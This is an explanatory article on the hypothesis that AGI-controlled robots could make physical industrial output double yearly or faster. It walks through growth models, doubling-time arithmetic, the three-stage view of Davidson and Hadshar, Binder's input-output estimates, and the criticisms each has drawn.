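# The industrial explosion hypothesis: how advanced AI could rapidly expand industrial and military output

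## What an industrial explosion would be

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production that would begin once AI and robots could do the work people now do. Physical production here means steel, electricity, vehicles, computer chips and buildings, along with the machines that make them. Fin Moorhouse said on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) that the world economy has lately taken roughly 20 to 25 years to double. Under the industrial explosion hypothesis, physical output would double in about a year or less and keep doubling.

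The hypothesis assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. If AGI also had robots to operate, machines could mine ore, smelt metal, build more factories and assemble the robots to staff them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, acknowledges in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the factories and machines for this do not exist yet.

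The name echoes the older idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so its abilities grow ever faster. An industrial explosion would be slower, because it would depend on mines, power plants and building sites as well as software and data centres. It does not strictly require an intelligence explosion. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economists Trammell and Korinek found that automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically on its own, while automating research alone might not. Binder assumes no superintelligence and no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. Most other writers on the subject expect an intelligence explosion to come first and speed up the industrial one, because AI systems doing research could then design the robots and develop their control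 software.

### Why factories do not already multiply

Physical capital is the machines, buildings, vehicles and infrastructure that firms use to produce goods. People consume part of each year's output and invest the rest in capital. This investment must first cover repairs and replacements, and only the remainder adds new capital.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a fixed labour force keeps industry from snowballing. Factories make the parts of other factories, but extra machines soon have nobody to run them. Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the video game Factorio, in which players build factories that build more factories.

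If the number of workers stays fixed, each addition of capital raises output by less. Capital earns about a quarter of all income, a figure that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take from the economic historian Gregory Clark. In the textbook model of production, that share also determines how much output grows when only capital increases. Doubling every machine and building multiplies output by 2 to the power of one quarter, or about 1.19. Doubling them again gives four times the original capital but only 1.4 times the original output, while wear and tear has risen fourfold. Eventually, replacing worn-out machines takes everything the economy reinvests, and the stock of capital stops growing.

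Today's economy behaves much like this. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of its output. Most of the rest replaces old capital. Most growth in modern incomes has come from better methods.

If factories could also make the workers, in the form of robots and the chips that run the AI controlling them, the workforce would be part of the physical capital stock. Doubling that stock would then double output. Wear and tear would double too, so the same share of output would be left for expansion, and growth would compound for as long as raw materials lasted. Its pace would depend on how quickly mines, power plants, factories and robots could together produce a copy of the whole system, and on how much of the output their owners reinvested. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and their owners set three-quarters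 of them to copying, the stock would grow 1.75-fold every two years and double about every two and a half.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), imagine an array of factories that can reproduce only as a group. Each factory makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to be able to build another.

Labour used to be more responsive to output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that for most of the past 10,000 years extra output supported extra people, who produced more and had more ideas, and that growth sped up as a result. This feedback loop broke around 1880 because people had fewer children as they got richer. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. Machines that could substitute for workers would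 restore the loop and make it much faster, because they would take much less time to build than children take to raise.

### Doubling times

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, which means the doubling time stays the same. For a quantity that grows continuously at a rate g, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years and is 1.3 times its original level after ten. If output instead doubles every year, after ten years it is about 1,000 times (2^10) its original level, and the tenth doubling adds more than the first nine combined.

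Forecasts that sound alike can therefore imply very different growth rates. In September 2026 Elon Musk predicted that AI and robots would more than double the world economy in less than ten years, as NDTV Profit reported in *AI + Robots Equals To Over 100% Growth In Global Economy* (2026). That takes growth of a little over 7% a year. Davidson reserves the term "explosive growth" for anything above 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years and grows about 14-fold in ten. Writers on the subject also measure growth in two ways. If output doubles every year, it grows 100% from one year to the next, but its continuous growth rate is only 0.69.

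In superexponential growth, the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Davidson and Hadshar reason that the growth rate would stay constant if robot technology were fixed, and would double if robots became twice as easy to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to accelerate because an industrial base twice the size would also run twice as many AIs, and if the extra AIs raised efficiency at all, the next doubling would come sooner.

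A superexponential curve can't describe output for long. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, output would become infinite within two years, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. Davidson shows that the historical record leads to the same problem. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, and a simple curve that fits data back to 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson gives some weight to both this long acceleration and the steady 2% trend of the last century and a half.

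### Why count things instead of dollars

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size, adds up everything produced, valued at its price. An industrial explosion would change relative prices so much that measured growth would depend heavily on which prices were used. For example, suppose an economy spends half its money on trucks and half on haircuts. Automation then multiplies the number of trucks by 1,000 and cuts the price of each to a thousandth, while the number and price of haircuts stay the same. The economy has grown 500-fold measured at the old prices but only doubled measured at the new ones, and both measurements are correct.

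As farming became more productive, its share of the economy shrank, because people wanted only so much food. Agriculture once employed a large part of the American workforce and now accounts for less than 1% of US GDP, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, even though American farms produce no less than they once did. Economists use the term "cost disease" for the general pattern, in which activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of total spending. New kinds of goods also make growth harder to measure, because they have no earlier price to compare with.

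Binder and most others who write about an industrial explosion try to measure physical output, and Binder doesn't try to convert it into GDP. The supply of weapons and houses and the demand for human workers all depend on how much gets built, regardless of its price.

Physical output is also hard to express as a single total, because tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours can't be added without weights. The weights make no difference in an economy where every industry grows at the same rate, since a doubling then means twice as much of everything, but they matter during the transition, when robot production might go from almost nothing to tens of millions while the number of haircuts barely changes. What a doubling means therefore depends on what is counted. Davidson and Hadshar count robots and other machines that do physical work, while Davidson's 2021 threshold refers to gross world product,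 the GDP of the whole world. Machinery could in principle double every year while GDP grows modestly.

### How the idea developed

The economist Robin Hanson announced a first draft of *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* in September 1998. The version that people usually cite is Hanson (2001), *Economic growth given machine intelligence*. It takes a standard growth model and changes one thing: labour becomes the sum of human workers and machines able to replace them, and the number of such machines can rise as fast as demand for them. The economy's steady growth rate is then

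g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is general technical progress, h is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ give the importance of human labour, ordinary capital and computers in production. Hanson set a at 1% and h at 1.5%, let computer prices halve every two years (which makes p about 35%), and chose weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. That gives growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years. When machines take over the labour, its weight passes to computers, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. The top of the fraction grows about fivefold, the bottom halves, and growth jumps to 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months. If work that only humans could do kept a weight of 0.05, the doubling time was 27 months.

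Much of this speed comes from the assumption about computer prices. The model also assumes no delay between paying for new capital and using it. Hanson also mentioned a projection from historical trends that put the median date for a shift to doubling times of one or two years at around 2025, but no such shift had happened by the end of that year.

In a June 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson asked whether economic growth above 30% a year could happen by 2100. Many ordinary growth models predict it once capital can substitute for labour, because more capital then yields more output, which yields more capital. Davidson called the outcome "plausible but far from certain". Academics were much more sceptical. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, though the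 organisers had shown them only twentieth-century data and had not mentioned AI.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 14 June 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, asked how long a set of computers, robots and factories would take to produce an equal set. A $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year pays for itself in months, but that is only the financial return. Firms spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. For an economy to double in one year, it has to build the entire factory for that year's production, which raises capital costs about tenfold. Shulman thought that mass production, better design and the elimination of wages would offset this increase, so that the number of robots would double in under a year and later in months. These were rough estimates given in conversation, and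 later writers have tried to make them more precise.

Aschenbrenner's essays brought the idea to a much wider audience in June 2024. They described self-replicating robot factories covering the Nevada desert, growth of "30%/year and beyond", and an overwhelming military advantage for whoever held superintelligence. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse described an industrial explosion that would follow a surge in technology, with output doubling every few years or even months. In May 2025 Davidson and Hadshar published a research note, which they labelled rough, on how such growth might unfold.

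Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) bases its estimate on US government accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The estimate allows for construction time and, unlike Hanson's model, requires no technical progress once machines have replaced workers.

### The main views and what divides them

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in three stages, starting with AI directing human workers and ending with machines that could double in number within days or weeks. Binder holds that, with robots in place of people, today's production methods could double output about once a year.

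Many economists expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that stay slow while others speed up, would limit the explosion. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI but consider GDP growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Binder replies that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, which "may be right" but is a claim about technology, not economics.

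Much therefore depends on whether an AI that can do office work can also do physical work, and on how many tasks would still need a person. Even people who expect full automation disagree about how long the first doubling would take, starting from an economy with very few robots, and about how much growth energy and minerals could support. The political stakes depend on whether one country could outgrow the rest, whether it could turn that production into military superiority, and whether an opponent's nuclear weapons would cancel the advantage.

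## The view that growth would come in three stages

In their May 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. First, AI would direct human workers. Robots would then take over the physical work, and eventually very small machines would build most things. None of the stages is inevitable, because people could stop at any point. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. The arithmetic is simple enough to check, and a few of the results differ from the printed figures.

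### Why industry would follow software

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than running mines and factories, and it happens entirely on computers. Documents, meeting notes and screen recordings already show how people do office work, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. They therefore expect the intelligence explosion to begin before the industrial explosion.

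They also expect it to run faster. By their estimates, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The robot range comes from Goldman Sachs, which forecast that costs would fall 15–20% a year and later estimated that they had recently fallen 40% a year. The estimate for computing power is probably too optimistic. A reader pointed out that doubling has taken more like four or five years for the best chips since 2008, and the authors agreed. Progress in algorithms is therefore the main reason to think software improves faster than robots.

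Copying also takes longer in the physical world. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build its first million. Training an AI takes months, while building a new factory usually takes one to two years.

Once industry started to grow quickly, it would also speed up AI progress. More power plants and chip factories would let companies run more AIs and bigger experiments, and some technologies might barely speed up until researchers had the physical equipment to test them. A reader suggested that the intelligence explosion might depend on a large expansion of energy and computing, and the authors agreed that it might. In that case, the two explosions would start to overlap early.

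Robots could also arrive before the AI that would make full use of them. Another reader pointed to cars and drones, which manufacturers already build in large numbers and which lack only good enough software. If general-purpose robots spread in the same way, AGI would have a large stock of them to control from the start. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, doubts the whole framing. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu compares the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". If intelligence is only one ingredient of progress, as the comparison suggests, there is less reason to expect software to advance far ahead of industry.

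Davidson does not think a later start weakens the industrial feedback loop. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 22 January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*, he and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to think so is that a second automated factory adds as much output as the first even if nobody improves the design, whereas a second copy of an AI researcher speeds up progress only if discoveries are still within reach.

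### AI-directed human labour

Manual workers, including many people who had lost office jobs to AI, would wear phones or other sensors so that AI could watch their work and advise them in real time. AI would also use the data to redesign production and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar put this stage first because it needs better AI but not better robots.

On this view, physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years. More productive workers would contribute a factor of 2, better-run firms a factor of 3, and a larger manual workforce another factor of 2. These multiply to 12, rounded to 10. A tenfold rise over five years is 3.3 doublings, or one every 18 months. Output would grow this fast before robots had replaced any workers, so it matters a good deal whether the three factors are right.

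The factor for workers is based on studies of mostly manual jobs. In one, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average, and in another, 1.9 times. A factor of 2 therefore requires AI to make almost every worker slightly more productive than these top workers. David Manheim objected that these figures assume a bell curve, and that the possible gain is larger if a few workers are many times better than the rest. Benjamin Todd replied that measured output usually follows a bell curve, except in elite knowledge work.

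A bigger doubt is whether instructions can transfer skill at all. Physical skill takes practice, as another reader noted, and workers would struggle to get it if AI kept changing the process. The authors conceded that instruction alone might not make people as skilled as the best workers. There is also less to gain where machines determine the rate of production. Steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, and a more skilful operator can't do much to increase a furnace's capacity.

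Three papers imply that a firm two standard deviations above the average is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar used two standard deviations here instead of three because AI could not quickly replace a firm's equipment. Even so, some of a top firm's lead probably comes from better machines and better staff. The factor for workers already includes better staff, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice.

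The factor for extra manual workers looks weakest. Manual workers far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so the manual workforce would not double even if every office worker switched, and many would not want to. The new workers would also need tools and machines. In the textbook model from the previous section, where capital has a weight of one quarter, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7.

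If workers and firms improve by the low ends of the ranges and nobody changes jobs, output rises about 2.5-fold. If they improve by the high ends and the workforce doubles, output rises about 15-fold. The upper half of that range is hard to believe for physical output, because making ten times as many cars takes nearly ten times as much steel. One reader thought a tenfold rise was possible only if factories switched to products worth much more per tonne, such as robots. The value of output would then rise tenfold, but its tonnage would change far less.

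The estimate could be too low for poor countries, where typical firms are further behind the best, and the paper acknowledges that its numbers fit the United States better. It also says that the gain would arrive over several years and then run out, because the number of people to direct is limited.

### Autonomous robot factories

At that point, anyone who wanted more physical work done would have to build robots. Many would probably be humanoid at first, because today's equipment is designed for the human body, but later machines could take whatever shape worked best. Davidson and Hadshar measure growth in this stage by the time it takes to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, in two ways, that doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology and plenty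 of cheap AI.

One estimate compares the value of factories and machines with what they produce. US manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value, meaning their sales minus what they paid for materials and services. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6). The note attributes these figures to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis but gives them in billions rather than trillions, which can't be right, since manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of a US economy that was worth about $26 trillion that year. The note also writes the formula as value added divided by capital, when it should be the reverse, but neither error affects the result.

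Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they think this matters little because determined firms have built ambitious ones faster. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots would also cost money, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. They also suppose that better management by AI would shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, to a year or less.

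The step from two years to one depends on the AI being very good at running factories. In the note, Davidson and Hadshar credit this gain to "superhumanly smart and motivated AIs", but in discussion they said they were assuming AI no stronger than the best humans. Running factories around the clock also adds little in industries that already do it.

The starting figure of two years is too short, partly because it ignores the wear on machines. If machines lost 7% of their value a year, replacing them would take about $0.4 trillion of the $2.6 trillion and raise the doubling time to 2.4 years. Factories also buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which would have to double as well. Binder's input-output estimate, the subject of Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, includes those industries and still gives a doubling time of roughly a year.

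The largest omission is consumption. The authors acknowledged in discussion that if people went on reinvesting only a fifth of output, the number of robots would take five times as long to double, for example five years instead of one.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours and, under expert AI control, might do twice as much in each hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. At a price of about $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

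Robots would pay for themselves faster than their number could double because, as Shulman pointed out in 2023, the $100,000 price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. That cost is normally spread over about ten years, so doubling in one year would raise it tenfold per robot, and doubling in two years would raise it fivefold. Davidson and Hadshar judge that robots could just about cover this, because a robot produces six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct multiple is 4.8, but their conclusion still holds. If the whole $100,000 were factory cost, a robot's earnings would cover the increased cost at a doubling time of almost exactly two years. If factories made up half the price, the doubling time would be about a year and a half.

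Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, which would be enormously expensive and might be impossible. The pair therefore raise their estimate of the doubling time to one or two years. They then halve it to about a year or less, assuming that human thinking makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do that part for almost nothing.

They put less weight on this calculation, which has a weakness that the factory comparison avoids. A worker earns $40,000 because labour is scarce. As one reader objected, an extra robot would be worth less as robots became common, while land, materials and machinery would cost more. The payback time might well be months for the first robots but longer by the hundred-millionth.

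Davidson and Hadshar give two different estimates of the initial doubling time. In the main text of the Forethought note, they put it on the order of a year, "rather than a month or a decade". In the appendix that supports this claim, they conclude with "a few years, rather than months or decades". Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the stock by about 1,000, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about 10.

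They offer some reasons for optimism about the real world. People would still be helping to build robots, and manufacturers could convert existing factories before building new ones. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times. Those are weak precedents, though, because each industry was small and could draw workers, steel and power from a much larger economy, while an industrial explosion has to double that larger economy too.

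### How growth would speed up

Davidson and Hadshar expect robot technology to improve along an experience curve, the observed fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. The growth rate doubles each time the cost halves.

They found no trustworthy data for robots, so they looked at other products. For computer hardware and similar goods, production has had to double between 1 and 2.5 times for the cost to halve. For energy technologies the range is 2 to 10, and for chemicals 1 to 10. For the economy as a whole, the figure is 3. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of 1 for robots but has not published its raw data. The pair settle on 1 to 5 doublings for robots.

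Davidson and Hadshar use a far lower figure for computer chips, 0.2. One reader objected that the cost of chips falls by only 20–30% when production doubles, so halving it takes two or three doublings. The estimates differ because the reader counted chips produced, while the figures of 0.2 for chips and 3 for the whole economy come from economists who measured cumulative spending on research. Research spending on chips has grown much more slowly than the number of chips. To apply such figures to robots, Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. They think this is roughly reasonable, since more robots would mean more data and more experiments.

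Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and so on:

| Doublings | Time for each | Time since the start | Size of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 years | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 years | 512 times |
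| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 years | 4,096 times |
| 13 to 15 | 3 weeks | 5.8 years | 32,768 times |

Each set of three takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches but never reaches six years. Physical limits would slow growth before then.

The limit is twice the initial doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed to halve costs. If the first doubling took one year and costs halved every 1 to 5 doublings, the limit would be two to ten years away. If the first doubling took three years and costs halved every three doublings, it would be eighteen years away. Whether the first doubling takes a year or a few years therefore matters as much as the experience curve.

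A reader argued that superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot it built and so would improve along a steeper curve. The authors instead expected a single jump, after which progress would continue at the old rate. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, for example, doubling times might reach one month with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. The reader asked whether the same would hold for weaker designers, such as a group of ten-year-olds. The authors thought the children might get stuck and never produce a cheap robot. By the same logic, people might get stuck where superintelligent AI would keep improving. The authors also guessed that learning slows near the limits of a technology, until research opens up a new one.

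Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge a more serious problem. Their calculation assumes that all physical capital improves at the same pace as robots, but a single type with a worse experience curve could hold back everything else if nothing could replace it. Suppose nine-tenths of the cost of copying the industrial system halves after every three doublings, and the remaining tenth never falls. The total cost then can't drop below a tenth of its starting level. A doubling time that began at one year would level off at about five weeks, and growth would then stay exponential instead of accelerating. If the share that never falls were 30%, the doubling time would level off at nearly four months.

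Energy equipment is a plausible candidate. *Energy and Growth* (Lemoine, 2025) presents a model in which long-run growth is possible only with a manufactured energy source such as solar panels. The panels must either return enough energy relative to the energy used to make them, or be made by robots that are themselves made from robots and energy. A reader of the Forethought note estimated that a panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. The estimate applies to today's panels. Others replied that nothing in physics requires it to take that long, since some plants double in days on sunlight.

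### Nanotechnology and the speed of living things

Large machines can't keep getting faster forever. Davidson and Hadshar expect designers to turn to smaller ones, which have more surface for their weight and so can take in material faster relative to their weight. A cube shrunk to a tenth of its width has ten times as much surface per gram. If machines shrink far enough, the result is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. In the 2026 podcast, Forethought renames this stage "atomically precise manufacturing" and the robot stage "autonomous replicators".

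Living things show the same pattern. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions they grow from egg to adult in a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, two flies would become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats double in about six weeks. From these examples Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, and the podcast also discusses the case for weekly doubling. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* uses the comparison to suggest, more cautiously, that a machine economy might copy itself every few months.

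The pair had called days or weeks an upper bound on speed. A reader questioned why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since vehicles can go faster than cheetahs. The pair withdrew the term "upper bound" and added that the true limit could also be slower, because a fruit fly can copy itself but can't build a steelworks.

Animals also have an easier job than factories because they eat food that already contains the complicated molecules they need, while industry has to extract metals from rock. One reader estimated that extraction takes roughly 100 times as much energy per kilogram. The paper cites duckweed, a floating plant that makes its own food from sunlight and doubles in a few days. But duckweed gets its carbon from the air and its minerals already dissolved in water, and it has almost no structure to maintain. The same reader doubted that small size would help much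 once the machines were numerous, because they would pile up, block one another and trap heat like one large object.

Other readers wondered why a very capable AI would bother with humanoid robots when it might go straight to nanotechnology or engineered organisms. The authors thought there was some chance it would. Binder estimates growth from known technology and leaves these possibilities out. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder sets atomically precise manufacturing aside as speculative and argues that the mass of material in energy equipment, and the energy needed to make each kilogram, limit how quickly the equipment can generate as much energy as was used to make it.

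### How many robots the Earth could carry

Robots might reach the limits of available energy or materials before they became good enough to double their numbers in days, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots the Earth could support. They expect energy to run out before materials. The Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and a human body uses about 100 watts. If 5% of the sunlight powered humanoid robots as efficient as people, it could run 10^14 of them, or about 12,000 for every person alive.

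Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by the time of the note, so there is room for a billionfold increase. The pair assume that production must grow by a factor of between 10 and 100,000 for the doubling time to fall tenfold. If the doubling time starts at a year, a billionfold increase would cut it to a few days in the conservative case and a few hours in the middle one. In the aggressive case it would fall to less than a second, which is not believable and results from extending a curve fitted to ordinary industries across a billionfold increase.

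The billionfold figure also depends on counting only humanoid robots, and hardly any exist yet. The one-year doubling time covers factories, mines and power plants too, and the world already has many of those. Elsewhere in the note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If energy use grew in step with the whole industrial system, that would allow only 10 to 13 doublings. Under their middle assumption about learning, the doubling time would then fall to between two and a half and five weeks. That is at the slow end of their range of days or weeks, and it would require every important part of the system to keep getting cheaper throughout.

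## The view that today's methods already allow yearly doubling

Davidson and Hadshar reduce their doubling time to a year by assuming that AI would run factories far better than people do. Binder reaches a similar figure without that assumption. Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (revised 9 May 2026) models an economy in which machines replace every worker but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. This economy could double every 9 to 14 months if its owners reinvested everything, or every 15 to 26 months if people consumed a large share of its output.

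### Leontief's tables and von Neumann's problem

Binder relies on input-output tables, which are official accounts of what industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. A table might show how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft, and how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. A planner who wants more aircraft can then trace these purchases back to calculate the extra electricity needed. Binder recounts that Leontief used the tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners worried about war with the Soviet Union then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise again.

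Leontief's tables show what it takes to produce a given list of goods. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it made everything it used and put everything it made back into production. This is its maximum growth rate, also called the Von Neumann growth rate. It depends on what each industry uses up, how much equipment the industry needs, and how quickly that equipment wears out. One equation ties these together:

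x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

Here x is the list of what every industry produces in a year. A gives the materials used up per unit of output, and B gives the machines and buildings an industry must have in place to produce one unit a year. Each year a share d of that capital wears out, and g is the growth rate. In this equation, all output goes to supplying materials, replacing worn-out capital and adding the new capital needed for growth, so nothing is left for consumption.

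### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only materials and machines. Making one unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials, and making one machine uses up 0.5 units. Producing one unit of materials a year takes 1.6 machines, and producing one machine a year takes one machine.

If the economy makes 100 units of materials a year, 20 go back into making materials. The other 80 are enough for 160 machines. Making the materials takes 160 machines (100 × 1.6) and making the machines takes another 160, so the economy uses 320 machines in total. Each year it builds half as many machines as it has. If they never wore out, the growth rate g would be 0.5, and the economy would double in 1.4 years (0.69 / 0.5). If a tenth of them wore out each year, 32 of the 160 new machines would be replacements. The growth rate would then be 0.4 and the doubling time 1.7 years.

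Prices don't affect this ratio. If machines became twice as expensive, the figures in a dollar table would change, but 160 new machines would still be half of 320. Binder can therefore use dollar tables to answer a question about physical output.

The economy's growth depends on how machines are divided between the two industries. If 240 of the 320 machines were making materials and only 80 were making machines, the economy would produce 150 units of materials but could use only 70. It would build 80 machines a year instead of 160. The owners could fix this by putting new machines into machine-making until the two industries were back in balance. The turnpike theorem is a similar result for large economies. It shows that in any optimal long-term plan, the planner moves to the fastest-growing mix of industries and stays there most of the time. Today's economy is far from that mix, and Binder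 finds that reaching it would take several years.

The small economy also shows what would speed up or slow down growth. If the machines ran twice as many hours, half as many would do the same work. With 10% still wearing out each year, growth would more than double, from 0.4 to 0.9. Robots count as extra machines, so if replacing the workers required 10% more machines, growth would fall from 0.4 to about 0.35.

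### The calculation for the United States

The American tables track 402 industries, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 398 that appear both as industries and as goods. Mathematically, there must be a single maximum growth rate and a single set of proportions that achieves it, and a computer can find both by solving the equations.

Binder starts with official estimates of the equipment and buildings that each industry owns, worth about $27 trillion. He then adds roads, water systems and public power utilities, for a total of about $34 trillion. The model has no foreign trade, so the economy has to make whatever America now imports.

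The capital figures are less detailed than the rest. They cover only about 70 groups of industries and use the same amount of capital per dollar of output for every industry in a group. A machine-tool maker is therefore assumed to need as much capital for its output as the average machinery firm. This would matter little in today's economy, where machinery is 1.1% of output, but it matters more in the fastest-growing economy, where machinery is 17.1%.

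Construction would be the largest industry, rising from 4.7% of output to 19.5%. Primary metals such as steel would rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. These shares use current prices, which would change a great deal, so they are only a rough guide to such an economy's makeup.

### What it costs to replace the workers

Binder estimates that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000, because its parts would be much like a car's. If it worked almost nonstop in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder treats humanoids as the cautious case because he thinks purpose-built machines would usually be cheaper. For example, a self-driving van is better than a van with a robot in the driver's seat.

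The AI that controls the robots would run in data centres, along with the AI that replaces office workers. The computing power this would take is much less certain. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second would plausibly match a human brain, within a range that spans a factor of 10,000. A server with eight AI chips does about 30 times that. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one server could replace about 130 of them. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. The 130 workers cost about $9 million a year at $70,000 each, so the server would pay for itself in two to three weeks. Binder says about a week, but the model uses the longer figure.

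The results depend heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. Binder considers four levels: current operation; full capacity during existing shifts; day-and-night operation in an emergency such as a war, with pauses for maintenance and tool changes; and the theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week without pauses. The table gives the maximum annual growth rate at each level.

| How hard the equipment works | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
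|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Binder expects a robot economy to run between the emergency level and 168 hours a week. Robots could change tools faster than people do, but furnaces would still have to cool and parts would still break. The figures for factories come from a survey in which the Census Bureau asks plants how much more they could produce. The survey leaves out construction, so Binder estimates that industry's spare capacity from the 40 hours a week its workers now put in. This estimate is one of the weaker ones, which matters because construction would be the largest industry.

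The model also assumes that a machine wears out at the same speed however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to output, the rate would fall by about 0.025 at the emergency level and 0.09 at 168 hours a week, too little in either case to change the conclusion.

At the central cost estimates, robots and computing barely slow growth, because the economy spends far more on buildings and machinery than on replacing workers. In the August 2026 essay, Binder writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect the growth rate significantly, but his own table shows a cut of about two-fifths. At the emergency level, the doubling time rises from about 10 months to 18, which is still very fast by today's standards. A tenfold increase is not an extreme case. It puts a robot at $300,000, and Binder says humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because manufacturers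 build so few. For computing, it covers only a small part of the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate. Binder has said in discussion that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could be a strong drag on growth, though he would expect the drag to be temporary.

### Would another country's figures give a different answer?

To check whether the American tables happen to suit an economy that copies itself, *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The tables for this comparison are cruder, with 45 industries instead of 398, and give the United States a rate of 0.54 instead of 0.61. Germany is slowest at 0.39, which means doubling in 1.8 years. France reaches 0.68 and doubles in one year. Binder excludes Britain (0.92) because its capital data look faulty, and Ireland (1.14) because multinational companies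 report profits there that they earn elsewhere. The other 16 countries average 0.54.

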